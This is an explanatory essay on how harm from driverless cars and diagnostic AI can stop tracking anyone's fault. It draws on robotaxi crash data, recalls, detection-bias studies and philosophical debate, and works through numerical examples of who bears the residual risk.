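# Who bears the residual harm when AI errors stop tracking individual fault

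## What does it mean for harm to follow fault, and what is residual harm?

When people drive cars, diagnose illnesses or make official decisions, their mistakes sometimes injure someone. In both law and everyday morality, people then usually ask who was careless. AI systems now do some of this work. They may injure fewer people in total, but some of their mistakes happen without anyone being careless. Who should bear the resulting harm is a question for moral philosophy and for tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them. Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, where driverless taxis ("robotaxis") already carry passengers, with less from medicine.

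Harm follows fault when a man drives home drunk, leaves the road and dies against a tree, but not when a passenger belted in the back of a robotaxi is injured because the car's software misreads the scene ahead. The drunk driver is an invented but ordinary example, while the passenger has real counterparts. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren and lights on. The rules of the road required the robotaxi to yield, and the collision injured its passenger.

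*Fault* is a failure to take the care that others could reasonably expect of a person or firm, and negligence is its legal form. A person can be at fault despite good intentions. In the leading case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a farmer heard that his hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because it measured him against a reasonable person. The standard requires no more than reasonable care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drivers owe other people a duty not to injure them carelessly, whereas someone who blasts with dynamite owes a duty not to injure them at all.

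Harm tracks fault if it can be traced to somebody's carelessness, whether it falls on that person or on someone else. The drunk driver's death tracks fault because his own carelessness caused it. Had he killed a sober cyclist instead, the cyclist's death would also be *fault-tracking harm*, because it would be traceable to the driver's carelessness. The robotaxi passenger's injury may not track fault. If nobody in the car, on the road or at the company was careless, the injury comes from a *system error*, a harmful mistake by an AI system that no individual's carelessness explains.

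*Residual harm* is the harm that still occurs after everyone has taken due care, and it long predates AI. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) discusses a driver who is sober, slow and fully attentive when a child runs out from behind parked cars, too late for anyone to stop. The child dies, though the driver has done nothing wrong. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar case in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran towards a school from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, opened an inquiry into the cause. If it finds that no driver, human or machine, could have stopped in time, and that the car's speed was right for the street, the injury would be residual harm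 without any system error.

Safety engineers use a similar term, *residual risk*, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) defines as the risk that remains once all the safety measures are in place. Unlike residual harm, residual risk exists before anyone gets hurt, and it includes all the risk left after the measures the maker actually took, however few. A firm that skimps on testing leaves a large residual risk, but because the firm was careless, the injuries that follow are not residual harm.

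### Two changes that automation can bring

Replacing human drivers with software may change who gets hurt. Some people now die on the road through their own carelessness, like the man who hit the tree, whom a driverless car would have taken home. When a driverless car does crash, it may injure a passenger or pedestrian who did nothing careless, so harm moves from careless victims to careful ones.

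It may also change whether anyone is to blame. A drunk driver can kill a careful cyclist, and so can a driverless car that fails to detect one. The cyclist is not at fault in either case, but the family can blame the drunk driver and may find nobody to blame when the car was driverless.

Either change can happen without the other. If a developer carelessly ships bad braking software and it injures a passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk, the harm has moved to someone who took care, but it is still traceable to the developer's fault. In the example of the two cyclists, the victim is careful in both cases, but only one of the injuries is traceable to someone's fault.

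An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that 100 people die on a region's roads. Of these, 45 die through their own carelessness, 45 are careful people killed by someone else's carelessness, and 10 are careful people whose deaths are nobody's fault. Driverless cars then change these numbers to 5, 5 and 30, which brings the total down to 40. Deaths that are nobody's fault have tripled and risen from a tenth of the total to three quarters, and careful people have gone from 55 per cent of the dead to almost 90 per cent. Yet the number of careful people killed has fallen from 55 to 35. If deaths that are nobody's fault rose to 60 instead, the total would still fall, to 70, but 65 careful people would die, more than under human driving. A falling total is compatible with either result, and only crash statistics can show which is closer to the truth.

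Diagnosis differs from driving because patients rarely cause their own misdiagnosis. The victim is nearly always someone who took care, whether a doctor or an AI reads the scan, so automation mainly affects whether anyone is to blame. The best-known breakdown of human diagnostic errors, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005), examined 100 errors, 33 of them fatal. Only seven were "no fault" errors alone, a category that *Framing diagnostic error* says covers diseases with untypical symptoms and patients who give incomplete or inaccurate information. In the other 93 cases, the reviewers found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Clinicians' reasoning contributed to 74 per cent of cases, most often because a doctor stopped considering alternatives too early. Organisational problems such as poor procedures and communication contributed to 65 per cent.

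Graber and colleagues drew their cases from autopsy discrepancies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so seven in a hundred is not a rate for medicine as a whole. A contributing factor is also not necessarily negligence, since a competent doctor can choose the likelier diagnosis and be wrong. Still, in almost every case a reviewer could name something that a person or a hospital might have done differently. If an AI system misses a tumour because of some quirk in what it learned, the patient is no worse off than if a doctor had missed it, but a reviewer may find much less that anyone might have done differently.

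### Suffering the harm, paying for it and answering for it

To "bear" a harm can mean to suffer the injury, to pay for it, or to answer for it by taking the blame. These can fall to different people or companies, as they did after an Uber test vehicle fitted with the company's own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family within a fortnight, on terms that the family's lawyer did not disclose (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment five years after the crash and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). So Herzberg suffered the harm, Uber paid for it and Vasquez answered for it.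 The person who answers for a harm may not be the only one at fault, and Vasquez's lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame.

Although an injury can't be transferred, its financial cost can fall on the victim, the user, the maker, or everyone who pays an insurance premium. Blame is harder to transfer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that publicly blaming a car's user for a death the user had no real chance of preventing is a kind of defamation, because it asserts something false about that person. They see no such obstacle to making users share the financial cost. The machine can't take the blame either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI system has roughly the standing of a dog in tort law, in that it can injure people but cannot be legally responsible for doing so. After a system error, somebody will therefore bear the cost, even if only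 the victim, but there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

### How a system can err without anyone being negligent

Part of the explanation is that developers train a modern driving or diagnostic system on data instead of writing down most of what it does. Its behaviour in a new situation depends on learned patterns that nobody chose individually and that are hard to inspect. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the resulting problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises him as holding that the makers of such machines cannot foresee what the machines will do and so lack the control that responsibility requires, which leaves society to ban the machines or accept that nobody is responsible. The choice seems starker than it has to be, because a maker who cannot foresee a particular error can still foresee that there will be errors, and can test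 for them, limit where the system operates and set money aside.

Rare situations are another source. Public roads produce combinations of circumstances that no test programme covers, and sensors give an incomplete picture even of familiar ones. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus after tracking its front half and disregarding its back half. In June 2022 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, stopped partway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn across its path. The car went straight on and hit it, McFarland writes in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*. Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of that kind, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration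 (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The oncoming driver was speeding, so the harm still partly followed fault. Rare situations remained a problem in July 2026, when the robotaxi company Zoox recalled software that might fail to detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

Rarity is a weaker excuse than it looks, though. In 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to the right, dragging the person about 20 feet. Fortune (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that, without new software, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such crashes. Koopman and Widen reject the company's portrayal of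 the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They argue that a vehicle that has just struck a pedestrian should not move until it has established where that person is. A developer could have thought of that precaution without foreseeing this very unusual sequence of events.

Finally, no regulator demands perfection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a 5 mph speed limit would prevent most traffic deaths, but societies decline to impose one because they would lose too much else. Rules for machines follow the same reasoning. UN and EU regulations on automated driving treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Under *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of high-risk systems must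 reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable" and must test against "probabilistic thresholds". These duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Teichmann concludes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that compliance does not mean zero risk. If the threshold for a diagnostic tool were one missed case in a thousand, a developer could meet it exactly and the tool would still give a false all-clear to one in a thousand patients with the disease.

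Developers can still be at fault when their software misreads a scene. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB also found that Uber's design ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver, Vasquez, to intervene, that she was looking at her phone, and that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and supervised its drivers badly. The error therefore tracks Uber's fault as well as Vasquez's. Fault can also depend on when an error occurs. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and a software patch failed to fix the problem, as The Next Web reports in *Waymo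 issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Perhaps nobody could have anticipated the first such mistake, but once a company knows of it, somebody decides each day to keep the cars on the same roads, and that decision can be negligent.

Harm that is nobody's fault is also different from harm that is the fault of someone who can't be identified. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) asks how negligence law can govern cases in which courts cannot identify and assign fault, which covers both kinds. Only the first kind is residual, but an injured person who sees only a machine's mistake cannot tell which kind it is. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that had its stop arms out. There was no crash, and to a bystander it would have looked like purely a software failure. The NTSB established that the car had first sent a prompt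 to a human assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and that the car then drove on.

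## How much harm follows fault today, and what does automation change?

In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). No official statistic sorts these deaths by fault. The nearest substitute is a count of deaths involving careless behaviour. Drunk driving is the clearest example, since almost nobody would call it reasonable care. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), 11,904 people, 30 per cent of the total, died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. About three in five of them (7,247) were the impaired drivers themselves, who made up about 18 per cent of all road deaths. The rest were 1,483 of their passengers, 1,858 people in other vehicles and 1,316 people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

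NHTSA counted 11,288 speeding-related deaths in 2024, 29 per cent of all traffic deaths. It classes a crash as speeding-related if police charged a driver with a speeding offence or noted that a driver was racing, over the limit or too fast for the conditions. These deaths overlap heavily with the drunk-driving deaths, since 40 per cent of the speeding drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes were also drunk. Among people who died in cars and light trucks and whose seat belt use is known, 48 per cent were not wearing one, though only about 9 per cent of adults in front seats normally go without.

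All these categories only approximate fault. A driver over the alcohol limit may die because a sober driver ran a red light, and NHTSA warns that its alcohol figures do not show that drink caused any given crash. An unbelted passenger is careless about her own safety but did not cause the collision. The categories also miss many cases of fault. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes, 57 per cent were not drunk, speeding or unbelted. Some of these drivers were careless in other ways and others were in the path of somebody careless, so the figure is not the share of fatal crashes that were nobody's fault. Crashes involving a distracted driver, for instance, killed 3,208 people. Hit-and-run crashes killed 1,749 pedestrians, a quarter of all the pedestrians who died, and somebody may well have been at fault in those cases without being identified.

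About a third of the drivers in fatal crashes were drunk, speeding or both. Because a crash is somebody's fault if even one driver was careless, the share of road deaths that follow fault is probably well above a third, but the exact number can't be calculated from these records.

### What changes when software drives

The most detailed comparison comes from the self-driving car company Waymo. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026, and compares the cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to file. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the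 districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Both sides include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

By this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. The correction for unreported crashes explains little of the difference. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, and the figure for serious injuries does not use it.

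The reductions differ greatly by crash type. The table shows the main types of injury crash, with each type's share of the total in brackets. The totals, about 1,024 crashes for human drivers and 183 for Waymo, include a few types not shown.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 (39%) | 15 (8%) | −96% |
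| Front-to-rear | 169 (17%) | 88 (48%) | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 (9%) | 7 (4%) | −93% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 (7%) | 2 (1%) | −97% |
| Side against side | 68 (7%) | 12 (7%) | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 (6%) | 9 (5%) | −86% |
| Secondary (an earlier collision sets it off) | 55 (5%) | 23 (13%) | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 (4%) | 8 (4%) | −82% |

Driverless cars have almost eliminated single-vehicle crashes, in which a driver typically leaves the road or hits a fixed object. These include crashes in which a drunk driver is killed hitting a tree, so the harm that careless drivers do to themselves falls the most. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only half and now make up almost half of the remaining crashes.

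In most rear-end crashes involving a robotaxi, the robotaxi is the car in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar result for all the operators that file federal reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

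Teoh and colleagues also provide the best outside check on Waymo's totals. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Among these, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. However, the sample was much smaller, with 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles, and the mileage came from Waymo, the only company that publishes any. The results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

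Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 44 per cent of the more severe crashes when the car was occupied but in only 14 per cent when it was empty, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement, but robotaxis would still injure more passengers than today's figures suggest if they carried passengers on every mile.

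The largest gap in the data is on deaths. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's mileage would produce only about three deaths, and the company does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The best data on human fault cover deaths, but the best data on driverless cars cover injuries, which may divide differently between careless and careful people.

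Waymo's benchmark is also an average of all human driving, including drunk and reckless driving, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver gains as much. Waymo says it cannot easily construct a benchmark of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Whose fault are the crashes that remain?

Waymo does not publish fault figures because it considers fault a legal question. Insurance claims offer an indirect measure, since people normally claim on another driver's liability insurance when they think that driver was to blame. Waymo (2024) describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. The counts, which Human Progress quotes, are small. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have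 had 78 and 26. Injury claims fell further than injury crashes, as one would expect if other road users cause more of the crashes that remain. However, the claim and crash figures cover different periods, and two injury claims are too few to support a conclusion.

Individual crash reports are more informative. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction in 12, and someone ran into a moving Waymo in another 12. In two crashes nothing touched the Waymo, and in the last four the fault was mixed or unclear. The crash involving the child in Santa Monica was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame. The car had braked from 17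 to 6 mph, but it was near a school at drop-off time and perhaps should already have been going more slowly.

A car can contribute to a crash without hitting anything. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI also describes two Waymos that may have braked for no reason before other cars hit them from behind, and one that was stopped in a no-stopping zone. With the four unclear crashes, that makes about eight doubtful cases out of 78. Even if there were twice as many, other people's mistakes would still be the main cause of about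 four fifths of the crashes.

These descriptions come from Waymo, though, which may matter. Jang had a language model read the operators' accounts and told it to decide, from the contact alone, which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. The accounts may mislead human readers just as easily. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an insurers' trade association wants credible data on what causes the losses, among other things, before insurers price automated miles differently.

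With that reservation, most of the remaining harm still follows fault, usually a human driver's, unlike in the invented region, where three quarters of deaths were nobody's fault. Not every robotaxi failure is a system error, either. In an earlier set of 45 serious crashes, the one most clearly attributable to Waymo happened when a front wheel came off, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. A careless mechanic may well be at fault for a loose wheel.

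The victims have probably changed more than the causes. Robotaxi passengers don't drive, so they can hardly cause a crash except by opening a door at the wrong moment. That happened in three of those 45 crashes and injured people on bicycles or scooters, according to Futurism's *Wreck Less*. Injured passengers are therefore nearly always people who took care. Their share of all the injured is unknown because the federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

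Today's pattern may also change as automation spreads. Other people cause most of Waymo's remaining crashes because nearly all other drivers are still human. If software replaced those drivers too, most of the rear-end crashes would disappear. The total would be much smaller, and the doubtful cases would make up a much larger share of it. The share of harm that is nobody's fault could then rise steeply even if system errors did not increase.

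### Are system errors evenly spread?

People who use the roads equally may not run an equal risk from system errors. Some evidence comes from tests of pedestrian detection, the software that picks people out of a camera image. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled pedestrians by age, gender and skin tone. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported a gap of about 7.5 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians, which widened in poor light. Wilson and colleagues had found a similar gap in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained it.

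How much of this applies to real robotaxis is uncertain. The researchers tested publicly available detectors on still images, whereas a Waymo also has lidar and radar, which measure distance without depending on skin tone, and it sees each person many times as it approaches. In Waymo's results, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent, those that injured cyclists by 86 per cent and those that injured motorcyclists by 82 per cent, so the people with the least protection gained at least as much as everyone else. But these figures aren't broken down by age or skin tone, and seven pedestrian crashes would be far too few to break down by either. Children could therefore have gained less than the average pedestrian.

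The benefit also varies by city. Injury crashes fell by 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

Recalls give better evidence of uneven risk because they identify the situation in which the software fails. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two recalls of its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such mistakes would seem like freak events to most people, but they are a job hazard for those who repair freeways or direct traffic,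 and one that attentive human drivers would seldom create.

Recalls of this size also show that the whole fleet shares each software flaw, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people near one car. Suppose that each of 4,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the fleet makes about four a day and rarely more than a dozen. If a single event triggers the same flaw in every car, the fleet makes 4,000 errors on one day in 1,000, on average, and none on the other days. The average is four a day in both cases, but the variance is 4,000 times greater when the cars fail together.

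Most real flaws lie between these extremes, because a closed ramp confuses only the cars that reach it. A few have come close to the second. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that large numbers of Waymo's cars froze during a power cut in San Francisco. Failures that are acceptable when spread over a year may overwhelm hospitals or block ambulances if they all happen in one afternoon. But a company can correct a shared flaw in every car with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers, although an update can fail, as Waymo's patch for flooded roads did.

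A shared flaw can also harm the same person repeatedly. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems trained on the same data. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all use the same screening software, all five will reject one in five, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

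In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. An applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many deciders use the same arbitrary rule and shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities. As one remedy, they consider adding some randomness so that different people lose out in different places. Their argument concerns opportunities such as jobs and loans, and it does not transfer neatly to road safety, where deliberately varying the software could mean giving some cars a worse version. But the concern about repeated errors still applies. A wheelchair user whom one company's software recognises poorly would meet the same weakness at every crossing in the city, whereas careless human drivers do not all overlook the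 same people.

### Errors in diagnosis

Doctors already make more errors than most patients probably expect. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that doctors miss or misidentify dangerous diseases in about 11 per cent of cases, and that some 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled as a result. They extrapolated from studies of particular diseases to the whole country, so the estimates have limited precision.

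AI systems can now do considerably better than doctors, at least in simulations. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent, which means 17 errors per hundred cases for the system and 64 for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and physicians 47 per cent.

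These totals don't show which patients the 17 are. They may all be among the 64 whom the physicians also got wrong, in which case changing the diagnostician harms nobody. At the other extreme, a physician might have diagnosed all 17 correctly. Both possibilities fit the published percentages, and only a case-by-case comparison could distinguish them. Unlike most of Waymo's remaining crashes, these errors also can't be blamed on a careless driver.

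Studies of medical images suggest that such errors affect some groups of patients more than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021) that AI systems more often declared a sick patient's chest X-ray healthy when the patient was female, Black, Hispanic, younger or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. This mistake is especially harmful because a patient wrongly declared healthy may go home untreated. Hospitals can look for it by comparing a tool's results across groups of patients, and a hospital that introduces a tool without doing so will find it hard to argue that a missed illness was nobody's fault.

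Patients usually protect themselves against a wrong diagnosis by getting a second opinion, which helps only if the second doctor tends to make different mistakes from the first. Toups and colleagues tested whether AI systems make different mistakes from one another in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that some people received a wrong result from every available system. Improving a single system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In images of skin disease, both doctors and AI systems were less accurate for some racial groups than for others, but the systems' shared failures also showed racial disparities that did not appear among the doctors.

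## Can careful people object to a system that lowers total harm?

Replacing human drivers with a safer system may change who dies as well as how many. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2013) raised this as an objection in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*. About 32,000 people a year were then dying on American roads. If driverless cars halved that number, they might save 20,000 people while being involved in the deaths of 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. The remaining 12,000 would die either way. Lin found any such trade of lives troubling, and more troubling the more lives it involved. If the cars saved all 32,000 of the original victims but killed 31,000 other people, they would save 1,000 lives on balance, but people would hesitate to accept the exchange. One could insist that a system save two or three times as many people as it kills, but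 Lin considers any such ratio arbitrary.

Lin also offered the defence that if today's victims die by chance, there was never any reason why it should be them, so nobody is wronged when other victims of chance take their place. But the risk today is uneven, because drunk drivers are far more likely to die than sober ones. Automation may replace a careful driver's below-average risk with the same risk as everyone else's.

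In ANSI's *Could Driverless Cars Harm People That Human Drivers Would Not?*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins points out that many good policies change who dies. Campaigns against drunk driving persuade people to take taxis, and some of them presumably die in taxi crashes. Jenkins concludes that the right measure is the net number of deaths and injuries. But his example supports a narrower conclusion, because people who take a taxi instead of driving drunk lower their own risk, even if the taxi crashes. Sober drivers who hand control to software might not be lowering theirs.

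### Judging by each person's risk beforehand

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer Lin by asking what each person could expect when the decision was made. Suppose a friend advises a traveller to fly from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat, and the plane crashes. The advice was still in the traveller's interest. A modern glued-in windscreen occasionally delays rescuers long enough for someone to bleed to death, but it makes everyone who rides in a car safer, including the few it ends up harming. If driverless cars also lower everyone's risk, introducing them does not sacrifice Lin's 4,000 for the sake of the 20,000.

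This reply assumes that no identifiable group's risk would rise. If one group's risk did rise, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that it "could pose a major ethical problem". They could not then appeal to the number of lives saved, because they believe a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others.

Driverless cars may be less likely to meet the condition than windscreens or seat belts. A seat belt adds to the protection a careful driver gets from her own habits, while a driverless car replaces those habits with the software's. She gains overall only if the software is good enough to make up for the protection she loses.

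### A worked example

How safe the system has to be depends on how unequal the risks were to begin with. In an invented example, a region has 90,000 careful people and 10,000 reckless ones. Each careful person's yearly risk of dying on the road is 7 in 100,000, of which 3 comes from her own driving and 4 from other people's. Each reckless person's risk is 64 in 100,000, of which 60 comes from his own driving and the same 4 from other people's. Expected road deaths total 12.7 a year, split almost equally between the two groups. Everyone then switches to the system, which gives each person the same risk. The table shows the results, rounded, for three levels of safety.

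| | Human driving | Deaths cut by 40% | Deaths cut by 45% | Deaths cut by 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person's risk, per 100,000 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Reckless person's risk, per 100,000 | 64 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Deaths among careful people | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| All deaths | 12.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Careful people's share of deaths | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A system that cuts deaths by 40 per cent fails the condition. It prevents five deaths a year, but all the benefit goes to reckless people, and careful people end up slightly worse off. Careful people break even at a cut of about 45 per cent, because their old risk of 7 was 45 per cent below the average of 12.7. The more a reckless minority raises the average, the larger the percentage cut must be before careful people gain.

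Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that even a 5 per cent cut in deaths would be a powerful reason to promote driverless cars. In this region, a system that achieved that cut would raise a careful person's risk from 7 to about 12. Their condition is therefore hardest to meet for the small improvements they hoped to welcome.

If total deaths fall by 82 per cent, the same as the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, each careful person's risk falls by two thirds, even though careful people's share of the deaths rises from half to 90 per cent.

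The result also depends on how much people travel. In an example from the researcher Jean-François Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, human drivers kill seven people over a billion miles, and driverless cars, which are 30 per cent safer, kill five. If people enjoy the new cars so much that they travel twice as far, ten people die. In the invented region, doubling travel would raise the break-even point from 45 to 72 per cent per mile. Passengers would get more journeys in exchange for the extra risk, but pedestrians would face more traffic without that benefit.

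### When only some people switch

Software will not replace every driver at once, and partial adoption changes the result in both directions. Suppose one careful person switches to the software while everyone else keeps driving. She still faces a risk of 4 from other drivers, but the software's risk replaces the 3 from her own driving. The average person's risk from their own driving is 8.7, because reckless drivers raise it so much. Software that cuts this average by 45 per cent would give her a risk of 4.8 instead of 3, and she breaks even only at a cut of about 66 per cent. Even a cut of 82 per cent lowers her total risk only from 7 to 5.6, since most of the remaining risk comes from other people.

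Now suppose that only the reckless people switch, and that they used to cause half of the danger to others. Careful people keep the benefit of their own driving and meet fewer reckless drivers. Even with the mediocre system, their risk falls from 7 to about 5.2, and total deaths fall by 57 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when everyone switched. Careful people can therefore benefit when the software replaces reckless drivers, even if having to use it themselves would make them worse off.

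Reckless drivers may not recognise themselves as reckless. Bonnefon and two colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans how many crashes would be avoided if everybody drove as they did, and 93 per cent answered at least 10 per cent. That could be largely accurate, although Bonnefon treats it as proof that people overrate themselves. In the invented region, 90 per cent of people are much safer than average, and if everyone drove like them, deaths would fall by almost 60 per cent. There is better evidence of overrating from another 1,000 people, whom Bonnefon's team asked to rank themselves. Most placed themselves above three quarters of all drivers, which cannot be true of most people. Some of those who would gain most from a driverless car probably believe they don't need one.

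### When errors cluster on one group

The worked example gives everyone the same risk from the software, but real errors may cluster, as the recalls over construction zones and the weaker detection of children suggest. Suppose the system cuts deaths by 82 per cent, but a quarter of the remaining deaths fall on 1,000 road workers who previously ran the same risk as other careful people. Their risk rises from 7 to 57 in 100,000, about eight times what it was under human driving, while everyone else's falls to 1.7. Total deaths are the same as when the risk is spread evenly. At this level of safety, any careful group is worse off than under human driving if its members' risk from the software is more than about three times the average.

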